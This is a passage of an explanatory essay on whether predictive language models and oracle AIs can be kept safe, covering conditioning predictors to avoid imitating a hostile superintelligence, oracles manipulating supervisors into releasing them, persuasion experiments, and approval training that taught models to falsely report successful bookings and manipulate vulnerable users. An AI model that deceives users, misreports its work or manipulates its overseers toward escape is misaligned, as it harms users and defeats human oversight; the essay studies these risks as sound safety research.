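Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with text-davinci-002. They gave the model the heading "The future of AI", and it produced a bland essay about jobs and possible misuse. When they added "This article was written by" after the essay, the model completed the sentence with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly after the heading, before any essay, it gave the name Sophia instead.

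One explanation is that the model treated the style of its own essay as evidence of a machine author. Another, mentioned by Hubinger and colleagues, is that only articles by AIs may name the author so late in the text. OpenAI had also fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, which may have inclined it to say that it was an AI. Hubinger and colleagues always had the model choose its most probable token. They got the same essay again on the same day, but a different one later. This is one essay from a model now several generations old, so it shows only that a model can make this kind of inference.

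Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem to grow for two reasons. As AI systems write more of the internet, any given page is more likely to have an AI author. And as these systems improve, high quality becomes evidence that an AI wrote the text. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by humans in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a computer. If the same change happens in research, asking a predictor for better research will increasingly mean asking it to predict what an AI would write.

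To exploit this, a hostile AI would only need to publish safety research that would mislead people if a predictor showed it to them beforehand. The predictor would get some details wrong and might be far less capable than the AI it was imitating, but Hubinger and colleagues think its best guess could still be dangerous. They compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act as a hostile superintelligence would. This person's advice would be untrustworthy, and several hundred such people could be a serious threat.

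Hubinger and colleagues expect models to predict the output of hostile superintelligences before anyone builds one. A predictor that assigns even a small probability to a hostile AI having produced a piece of work will raise that probability if people rarely produce work of that kind.

The counterfactual oracle would not help here, because its design removes only the oracle's own incentive to influence readers. If it accurately predicts a manipulative paper, its output will still be manipulative. The low-bandwidth oracle is more useful because an author who can say only "yes" or "no" has little room for manipulation, though such an oracle cannot produce a research paper.

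Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar restriction, accepting only mathematical proofs that a computer can check. They think it is unlikely to work because people don't know how to formally verify most of what they want from a powerful AI, and the checking system may have weaknesses, especially if people also read the output. They assume that reading a text the model predicts from a hostile superintelligence is always fatal. This is deliberately cautious, because a weak model's attempt at superhuman manipulation may well fail, but it explains why most of their remedies try to change who the predicted author is.

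### Why unlikely requests are risky

Bayes' rule shows how a request for better work can change the likely author:

P(AI | work) = P(AI) × P(work | AI) / [P(AI) × P(work | AI) + P(no AI) × P(work | no AI)]

Suppose a predictor gives a probability of 0.001 to a hostile superintelligence already existing in secret. Suppose also that this AI could produce any observation it liked, so that P(work | AI) is 1. Someone then conditions the predictor on a piece of research that people would produce with probability 0.01. The probability that the AI wrote it is

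0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

If people would produce the research with a probability of only 0.0001, the same calculation gives about 0.91. (All these figures are invented.)

| Probability that people produce the work | Probability that the hostile AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 91% |

The risk that the predictor is imitating a dangerous AI reaches one half when people are as unlikely to have produced the work as the hidden AI is to exist. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a floor on how improbable an observation can be before the predictor is probably imitating the AI. Adding more observations won't help if the AI could fake those too.

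Setting P(work | AI) to 1 assumes the worst case. It requires the AI to know which observation people will use and to arrange for the predictor to see it. If the AI would do this only one time in ten, the risk in the bottom row falls from 91 percent to 50 percent. The AI also can't match every request at once. Its probabilities of producing ten incompatible observations add up to at most 1, so they average at most one tenth. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the floor on the risk falls if the AI is less likely to produce the observation, but some minimum risk remains.

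The result also depends on the probabilities the predictor assigns, which its users may not know. They might think a nuclear war fairly likely and condition the model on one, while the model has learned enough about international politics to assign it almost no probability. The model would then treat a hidden AI as the more likely explanation for reports of the war. Uncertainty about what other companies have built could alone make P(AI) quite high by the time anyone has a predictor capable of useful research.

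### Worlds with less AI

A predictor asked about the future has to consider AIs that people may build later as well as any that exist now. The remedy described earlier, conditioning on a disaster at the world's chip factories, is meant to rule out the later ones. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest conditioning on a solar flare, a collapse of investment in AI, or a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work for many years.

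Suppose the model gives a 20 percent chance that a hostile AI will appear in the next ten years, and a 5 percent chance that people will otherwise solve the safety problem in that time. If someone asks for a solution dated ten years from now, the probability that the AI wrote it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83 percent. Now add reports from this year of a chip-factory disaster, which the model gives a probability of 0.01. Assume that the disaster would prevent anyone from building a powerful AI, and that only an AI that already exists could fake the reports. If that AI has a probability of 0.001, the risk is

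0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67

The disaster rules out most of the dangerous futures, but its probability is so low that the hidden AI remains the leading explanation. If the disaster were ten times as likely, the risk would fall to about 17 percent. People therefore want an event that would greatly slow AI but that the model does not rate as very unlikely, and there may not be many of those.

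Asking a predictor only about the near future leaves people less time to build a dangerous AI, but also less time to do the research themselves. A complete solution that appears within a year may therefore be even more likely to be an AI's work than one that appears within ten.

People could instead try to make the imagined AIs safer. They might condition on all the leading companies using a promising training method, or on better testing and more cooperation between companies than exist now. Hubinger and colleagues ask why people who had such a method wouldn't simply use it. Conditioning could still add things the real world lacks, such as cooperation, but Hubinger and colleagues don't think anyone has a good enough idea of what to ask for. They see this approach mainly as a backstop for cases where the attempt to exclude AIs has failed without anyone noticing.

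Another difficulty with predicting an ordinary future is that the more likely hostile AIs are to appear, the more often a good predictor will imitate them. If they are unlikely to appear, the future was probably going to be safe anyway. So conditioning reduces the overall danger only if it can extract safe research from predictions of a dangerous future, which is when the method is most likely to fail.

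### The past and filtered text

Predicting the past lowers the probability the model gives to a superintelligence already existing. A model trained only on text from before 2015, for example, might put it at one in a million. For work that people would produce with a probability of 0.0001, the risk would then be about 1 percent, compared with 91 percent in the table. But the model would lack everything people have written since, including most of what they have learned about AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building datasets now that are rich enough to use for training far into the future.

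Hubinger and colleagues also consider training a model on recent text and then prompting it with a past that went differently. If a model trained on data up to 2022 is given a prompt describing a nuclear war in 2020, its training data contains ample evidence that there was no such war. The model may predict what would follow the war, but it may also treat the prompt as fiction or as a sign that a superintelligence has tampered with the record. They think this approach is fairly dangerous unless people understand what the model is doing.

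Another option is to keep recent text but remove everything an AI wrote. The model would learn that AIs exist and that people write about them, but it would never see text written by one. The hope is that it would assume its "camera", the process that collects its text, never records AI writing, and so would never predict any.

Training a predictor never to predict an AI's text requires a very good filter to remove AI-written pages from its training data. If even a few get through, the rule "never predict an AI's text" no longer fits the data. Nobody can yet control which rule a model learns about how its data was collected. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because a hostile superintelligence could persuade people to write what it wants, and their pages would pass the filter.

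### Smaller requests

The risk grows as the request becomes less probable, so users could ask for less at a time. Suppose that instead of requesting a complete solution, which humans would produce with probability 0.0001, they make ten requests for partial results, each with a probability of 0.1. Each answer then has about a 1 percent chance of coming from a hostile AI. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one answer comes from a hostile AI is about 9 percent.

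A 1 percent risk per request is much lower than 91 percent, but the total risk grows with every request, and people should expect about one hostile answer in a hundred. However, the risks may not be independent. If whether a hostile AI exists is effectively settled within the model, and only its users are unsure, the answers will either all be safe or all be dangerous, and asking more often won't add to the risk.

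Hubinger and colleagues also mention comparing many answers to the same question and taking the majority answer. This could work if most answers come from human authors and no single hostile answer can do serious harm. A predicted AI that tried to hack the computer running the model, for example, might do its damage before the answers were compared.

The main drawback of parallel requests is that each produces only a short piece of work. Hubinger and colleagues have already ruled out feeding one answer into the next request, because research that appears overnight is itself suspicious. Any problem that needs years of connected thought therefore has to be divided into parts that people can solve separately. It is not obvious whether safety research can be divided this way.

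People could also ask the model how best to condition it. This is a smaller request than asking for a solution to the whole safety problem, so a human could more plausibly have written the answer. People would still need some reason to trust that answer. There might also be no safe method, and they would have used up their lead over less careful developers finding that out. Hubinger and colleagues point out that working on the question now has an unusual benefit, because the more progress people make, the more likely a predictor is to predict that later progress also comes from people.

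### The limit of human ability

None of these remedies makes it plausible that a human did work no human could do. Hubinger and colleagues accept this as a limit on the whole approach. They set the limit at what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years, and call this the "max human" level. Anyone who asks for more is almost certainly asking for an AI's work.

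The limit is on what people can safely ask a model for, and the model's abilities may go well beyond it. Hubinger and colleagues hope that the first models able to transform the world will fall below the limit, and that people can use them to work out how to make the next ones safe. They don't claim that conditioning can align models of any strength. If a model passes the limit before people have found another method, its owners will have to leave some of its abilities unused to stay safe, while less careful competitors may use all of theirs.

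A model restricted to predicting human authors will also say it is human if asked, because a human would. This is a smaller problem, but an assistant ought to say truthfully that it is an AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the model predict a human pretending to be an AI, or having another model rewrite the answers. Both would make the situation stranger, and a strange enough situation may again lead the model to predict an AI author.

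A human author in the predicted world could also be dangerous. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* describes the risk that simulated characters come to care about the world outside the simulation. Such a character might behave well until it saw evidence that its words were reaching real people. The post's example is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that nobody has factored it. The factors are very hard to find but easy to check, so a character who saw them might conclude that the text came from a real future and not from a simulation. People could describe the simulated researchers as sceptical of all such reasoning, but this extra condition may make the predicted world even less likely.

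### When the predicted world may itself be a simulation

The most extreme form of the objection involves the predictor from Christiano's argument, which suspects that its training data came from a simulation and expects whoever runs the simulation to intervene. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture. A hostile future AI could try to cause it by running many simulations of the predictor, which would give the AI some control over what the predictor expects to happen next.

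Conditioning offers little protection, because anything people condition on could also happen in a simulation. The probability of being in a simulation therefore sets another lower limit on the risk, and predicting the past doesn't reduce it. Training doesn't particularly push a model to consider simulations, which is somewhat reassuring, but a model that searches very generally for explanations of its data would consider them anyway. Hubinger and colleagues expect that people would need interpretability tools to be confident that a model didn't have this problem.

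A language model does not weigh every possible program, and even the idealised argument depends on a long list of assumptions. Anthropic capture is therefore much more speculative than the chess example, which assumes only that good work is evidence of an AI author.

### What models learn from text about AI

Researchers have more evidence on the related question of whether text about dangerous AIs makes models behave like them. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, wrote that there is evidence that pre-training on articles that expect advanced AIs to have bad goals makes a model more likely to develop such goals. He called for a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, then small comparisons of possible remedies, and finally a large trial by an AI company if the earlier results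 justified it.

Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* explains the theory in terms close to janus's. Models learn to play whatever role best fits the prompt, and their training text is full of stories about machines that deceive people and refuse to be switched off. Turner told the publication that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* gives the opposing view. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which has a stake in the question because it publishes scenarios about the future of AI. The group argues that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", because models learn from almost everything people have written, including thousands of stories about good AIs and millions about good and bad people. If experiments later show a real problem, it says, companies should clean their training data, for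 example by leaving out stories of misaligned AI, rather than expect other people to stop writing about the subject.

In a controlled experiment reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the training text discussed AIs behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45 percent to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

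Because the experiment varied the training text directly, it is much better evidence than finding that a model already in use sometimes behaves like a film villain. It supports the AI Futures Project's point that developers can deal with the problem through the data. It doesn't contradict the group's point about a single story, because Tice and colleagues deliberately changed the balance of the text, which an individual writer can't do. The models were small by the standards of 2026, and the effect may differ in larger ones.

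The result also complicates the proposal to filter out AI-written text. The filter would keep pages about AIs, and those pages changed the models' behaviour in this experiment. The remedy that worked for Tice and colleagues was to add more pages about AIs. If a language model writes them, as is common with synthetic text, a developer who follows this advice will be putting AI-written text back into the data.

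Their experiment is closer to the suggestion of making the imagined AIs safer. A model may sometimes predict an AI despite every precaution, and it then helps if the model has learned to expect AIs to behave well. Training text may teach this more reliably than a prompt, because it changes the model's expectations before anyone gives it an unlikely observation to explain.

None of this shows that a model will try to predict a real future superintelligence. A model can learn from stories that AI characters deceive people, and then write deceptive lines when a prompt casts it as an AI. The danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe requires a longer inference. The model would have to infer from the quality of some research that a hostile AI probably wrote it, although the prompt never mentions an AI, and then work out what such an AI would want its readers to believe. Tice and colleagues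 measured how models behave after training on text about AI, but did not test this inference. Researchers could begin to test it by giving a model papers of increasing quality on the same subject and asking who wrote each one. The "AI writer" transcript records a similar test on a single essay, without varying the quality.

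## Whether text output alone can manipulate its readers

A misleading research paper is dangerous only if it leads readers to do things they would otherwise have refused to do. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 that an oracle with its own preferences could gain power through social engineering, which means defeating a security system by manipulating the people who run it. Armstrong and O'Rourke, citing that paper, write that an oracle might feign benevolence, blackmail or bribe its controllers, or answer questions in ways that subtly change the world until somebody lets it out.

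There was little evidence either way at the time. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and another its supervisor, and the "oracle" surprisingly often persuaded the supervisor to release it. Since both players were human, the games are better evidence about supervisors than about machines. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore assume the worst, that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would lead to its release and that the oracle is clever enough to find it.

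### Answers too short to manipulate anyone

The low-bandwidth oracle rules out manipulative outputs by limiting the length of its answers. A message of n bits can take at most 2^n forms, so five bits allow 32 answers and ten bits allow 1,024. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and keeping every answer shorter than that. With a five-bit limit, people can also read all 32 answers in advance and remove any that worry them.

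The same limit makes the oracle less useful. Someone could ask which of 32 companies' shares will do best over the next week, and score the answer by

reward = (32 − r) / 31

where r is the rank of the chosen company. The best company earns the oracle 1, the fourth best about 0.90 and the worst 0. The oracle could also choose from a list of research projects. To judge its choice, Armstrong and O'Rourke would fund that project along with another drawn at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. But people have to think of every project on the list themselves.

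Several safe answers can also combine into an unsafe one. Suppose people trust any five-bit message but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half comes from a list of 32 harmless messages, but together they can form any of 1,024 messages that nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can verify the first half and reward the oracle for it before asking for the second. Each oracle must also maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many individually harmless replies.

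A language model can exceed the five-bit limit with its first token, since one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. People could still use the model as a low-bandwidth oracle by looking only at whether it gives "yes" or "no" the higher probability, but they would give up the long processes that interested janus and the research that Hubinger and colleagues hoped to get.

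A limit on bits restricts an answer's length but not the importance of the decision that depends on it. If a power company asks which of two control programs to install, and one has a hidden flaw, a one-bit answer that picks the flawed program can do serious damage without persuading anyone of anything unusual.

### How a text comes to be manipulative

The 2012 warning was about a system that picks its answers for their effect. If someone asks such a system whether it would be safe to connect it to the internet, it says yes, whether or not it is safe, because the connection would benefit it. Under both newer descriptions, the model has no goals for what its readers do, so it doesn't choose its words this way. That might not hold if training produced a deceptive agent or a predictor that favours self-fulfilling forecasts.

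A system can also produce manipulative text by accurately predicting what a manipulative speaker would say. Given the opening of a fraudster's letter to a lonely pensioner, a base model will probably continue with flattery, an emergency and a request for money. A real pensioner who received the letter might pay, even though the model has no desire for the money. Describing the model as a simulator explains this behaviour but doesn't prevent it. Hubinger and colleagues try to prevent it by conditioning the model on observations that make an honest author likely, which becomes difficult when the most likely author of the text is a dangerous AI.

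Training on human approval can produce manipulative text even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone and isn't predicting what a manipulative speaker would say. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant that fails to book a ferry ticket admits it 99 percent of the time and falsely reports success 1 percent of the time. The users can't see the failure, so they give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of the false reports and only 20 percent of the admissions. If the developers repeatedly train the model to reproduce the mix of replies that earned a thumbs-up, each round multiplies the odds of a false report by four. The model falsely reports success 39 percent of the time after three rounds and 91 percent after five.

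A base model isn't trained on readers' approval, but a prompt can make its output depend on approval. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on endorsements from experts, and experts sometimes endorse work because it is convincing. In another invented example, the model predicts that 2 percent of research reports will be correct, 8 percent wrong but convincing, and 90 percent wrong and unconvincing. Reviewers endorse these at rates of 90, 60 and 1 percent, respectively. Conditioning on endorsement raises the share of correct reports from 2 to 24 percent, but it also raises the share of convincing mistakes from 8 to 64 percent.

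The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to please its readers either, because no reader scores its answers. But only the low-bandwidth oracle gives some protection in all these cases, because it leaves little room for a manipulative message, whatever its source.

### How persuasive language models are

Armstrong and O'Rourke had to assume the worst about persuasion, but better evidence is now available. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were instructed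 to persuade people by providing information.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured each group's effect against a chat with an AI about a neutral topic:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
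| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of them a tool for practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, these debaters raised agreement by 9.7 points, but this was not a statistically significant improvement on their earlier results, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

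The AI lost its lead when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with persuasiveness.

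Limiting the output made the AI less persuasive, which gives some support to the idea behind the low-bandwidth oracle. But the limit was very loose by Armstrong and O'Rourke's standards, and an AI restricted to about 55 words at a time was still as persuasive as coached champions.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. This is evidence against the hope that attentive readers will notice when an oracle is misleading them.

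In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. So the AI could influence how people used small sums of money as well as how they answered a survey.

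When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and so was any lasting effect on donations. The participants had also volunteered for online studies, and the human persuaders were strangers to them. Changing someone's view on British policy is very different from persuading them to release a machine their employer has told them to guard.

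The models in these experiments were instructed to persuade people, so the results measure their ability to do so. They provide no evidence that a model would try to persuade anyone without being asked. Most people also would not consider an argument full of true claims to be manipulation.

### What training on approval does

Evidence about incentives has to come from models that developers trained on users' reactions. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic, meaning that its answers went too far in pleasing users. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

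The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because the update included several changes, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

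Approval also affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and the standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Even a model trained without ratings could become more flattering over time if its developers kept releasing whichever version users preferred.

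Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the good and bad ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

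Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model's travel-booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from travelling by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful activity, such as smoking, when a user was unsure whether to try it. The simulated users who took its advice tended to enjoy the activity at first and gave better ratings.

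Real users differ in how they react to flattery, so Williams and colleagues also tried a mixed population. In conversations modelled on therapy, most users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to do what they already wanted, such as taking drugs. The model's input included background details suggesting which users were gullible or too dependent on the model. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. Testing it on a typical user would probably not have revealed the problem.

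Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models a hidden space to reason in before replying. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the models justified whatever the training had rewarded. This suggests that training for approval can make a model manipulative without giving it a clear plan to manipulate anyone, although written reasoning may be a poor guide to how a model chooses its words.

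The main weakness of the experiment is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that the simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. But their argument needs only a small minority of real users to react roughly as the simulated ones did. The GPT-4o update had no controls but did involve real users, so it complements their controlled experiment fairly well. Both show the danger coming from a kind of training that neither janus nor Hubinger and colleagues had in mind when they described models that learn to predict text.

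### Plans that people follow

An honest oracle might still be dangerous if people do whatever it recommends. This argument came up again in 2025, when *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that if people carry out the experiments such a system suggests, or act on its advice in any way, "then it's an agent". On this view, the system acts in the world through the people who follow its plans.

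Another commenter replied that powerful agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to bring about certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An agent therefore has to change its output when people change how they will respond. An oracle chooses its answers by a standard such as truth, which does not depend on how people will respond.

For example, a captain asks whether a storm is coming and sails only if the answer is no. An agent whose goal is to keep the ship in port will say yes. If the captain stops trusting the agent and does the opposite of what it advises, it will say no. A truthful oracle gives the same answer in both cases, and the captain decides what to do.

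This is a good reply to the claim that acting on advice turns any adviser into an agent, but it is less reassuring about manipulation in general. A base model that continues a fraudster's letter passes the captain's test, because it would write the same letter however the real reader was going to respond, but the letter is still manipulative. A model trained on approval may also write the same thing to everyone, but it does so because earlier readers rewarded it. The commenter also sets aside self-fulfilling predictions.

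The way a user words a question can introduce selection for consequences even if the oracle doesn't. One participant in the *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discussion imagines asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installing it. If the user asks for the code that would earn the most money, a truthful answer is code selected for its effect on the world, and the user may not have thought to rule out theft. A conditioned predictor is somewhat safer because it gives the code that somebody would probably have written, and most programmers don't write code that makes robots steal.

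As acknowledged in the proposal itself, people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve some goal, doing what it suggests, and reporting what happened. The commenter who defended oracles agrees that such a feedback loop could easily produce dangerous agency, but finds a single written plan much less worrying. That seems right as long as somebody reads the plan and can judge it. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about inaccurate claims is a reason not to count on readers being able to judge it.

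The same commenter suggests judging systems by how they were trained. The danger grows as the training signal depends more on outcomes in the world, as those outcomes take longer to measure, and as more of the world lies between the model's output and its score. A system trained to raise a company's share price over several years would be at the dangerous end. A base model belongs at the other end because it is scored only on what it outputs. Training on thumbs-up ratings moves a model some way towards the dangerous end, because a person's reaction lies between the text and the score.

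Critics in the discussion accept this ordering but doubt that the safe end is safe enough for very capable systems. A program that only grades chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone plays the move it grades highest. A model that predicts deceptive agents might learn from them how to deceive. Several descriptions of the world might fit all the available data but imply different answers to questions nobody can check, and a superintelligent system could choose among them without people noticing.

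Another participant suggested that if agency is useful for a task such as curing cancer, a system trained to have less of it may need more computing power to do equally well, and that the extra power may itself make agency more likely to appear. The participant suspected that it might take experiments to find out which effect is larger.

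## Whether today's assistants and agents are still predictors

Training on thumbs-up ratings already makes a language model somewhat different from its base model, and developers now also reward models for completing long tasks. If this training has turned assistants and agents into something other than predictors, then "simulator" and "predictive model" describe only an early stage in their construction, and the dispute over oracle AI is about systems that hardly anyone uses.

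*The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, published in The New Atlantis in the summer of 2024, gave an early version of this view. It points out that language models began to depart from pure prediction with ChatGPT, the same product that led many people to say they just predict the next word. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and further training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. The adjustments were usually small, but the essay predicted that they would grow.

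Others think the change from predictor to agent has already happened. A base model that continues the record of a chess game predicts the moves those players would make, including blunders, whereas AlphaZero, which learned chess by reinforcement learning, tries to win from every position. The discussion of *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* includes the claim that post-trained language models now behave more like AlphaZero, as "an agent using the output of a simulator". *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* goes further and claims that talk of personas "completely breaks" under strong reinforcement learning, although it leaves open at what point this happens and how to measure it.

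The rival view is that post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the base model could already predict. Before post-training was common, people made rudimentary assistants out of base models by starting the prompt with sample conversations (fourteen in one project) in which an assistant behaved helpfully. The model then predicted what this assistant would say next. Marks and colleagues think a post-trained model still predicts what an assistant would say, and that post-training fills in the character's traits. They expect training to reuse the base model's mechanisms for simulating people because those mechanisms already exist, and because developers mostly reward behaviour that a helpful and knowledgeable person could plausibly show.

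### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

The mathematics of one common training method gives the persona view some support. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more likely. With no other constraint, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. Milder forms, with less fluent and less varied text, had already appeared in translation, summarisation and story generation.

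To avoid this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, base model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the price of each unit of difference. The model that maximises this objective gives every text the probability

p_new(text) = p_base(text) × exp(reward(text) / β) / Z

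where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(reward / β) as the strength of the evidence. On this reading, the training conditions the base model on an observation, roughly that the text is of a kind the reward favours.

Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.0001 to a ticket clerk apologising for a cancelled ferry and offering a full refund, and this reply earns one point more than any other. (The figures are invented.)

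| β | Factor, exp(1/β) | Probability of the refund after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | 0.99998 |

For β = 0.1, the calculation is

(0.0001 × 22,026) / (0.0001 × 22,026 + 0.9999) ≈ 0.69

A strong penalty keeps the clerk behaving much as clerks do in the training text, while a weak one lets the reward determine almost everything the clerk does. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as the difference between updating modestly on an observation and taking it as absolute truth.

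This kind of conditioning doesn't need reinforcement learning. A program can generate several texts and discard those that break a rule, such as a ban on swearing, which leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, Korbak and colleagues argue that it works because of the penalty. Reinforcement learning without the penalty damages the text, while related methods that only bring the model closer to a target distribution do about as well as reinforcement learning with it.

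But the formula describes the best possible model under this objective, and real training only approximates it. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account doesn't explain why, in some experiments, the average reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence. Explicit penalties may also matter less in practice than the formula suggests. Hubinger and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and co-authors in which stopping training early worked about as well as a penalty. At a given distance from the base model, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward that the score was meant to measure.

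Rewards are also an unusual kind of evidence, because developers choose them and they need not reflect any fact about the world. If users reward false reports of a successful booking, the model may condition correctly on those rewards and end up predicting which reports users reward rather than which are true.

The reading is harder to defend when the reward depends on the outcome of a long task. If the base model takes each step of a hundred-step job correctly half the time, it completes the job with a probability of 0.5^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. If success earns one point and failure none, β has to fall to about 0.014 before the trained model succeeds half the time. At that setting, a difference of a tenth of a point between two attempts multiplies their relative odds by about a thousand, so a small difference in score can outweigh a large difference in probability under the base model.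 Much of the record of such a task also comes from tools and other computers. Training can't make a convenient reply from them more probable, so the simple formula no longer holds exactly when their replies are uncertain.

Even where the formula holds, it can't show that a model has no goals. Korbak and colleagues connect their argument to "control as inference", which describes intelligent decision-making as a kind of conditioning. A model conditioned on having sold every ferry ticket by Friday would write whatever messages sell the tickets, and an observer would reasonably call it an agent. The mathematics can therefore describe both a predictor of helpful characters and a planner, and only evidence about trained models can help tell them apart.

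### What narrow training changes

The best-known evidence comes from Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then produced text expressing desires to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would have written each training example. To use invented figures, suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.90 that the Assistant is a careful programmer, 0.099 that it is a careless one and 0.001 that it is a malicious one. The careful programmer inserts a security hole that nobody asked for in 0.1 percent of programs, the careless one in 5 percent and the malicious one in 90 percent.

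| Insecure programs seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 13% | 73% | 13% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 23% | 77% |
| 3 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

Carelessness best explains one insecure program. But careless people don't make the same mistake every time, so by the third program malice has become far more likely. A malicious character would also say malicious things about other subjects.

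This account explains why a remedy called inoculation prompting works. Researchers train the model on the same insecure code but change the prompts so that the user asks for insecure code. A helpful programmer would also supply it on request, so the code is no longer evidence of malice, and the trained model does not become broadly misaligned. This is some of the strongest behavioural evidence for the persona view, because if the code alone caused the misalignment, the result would be the same in both cases.

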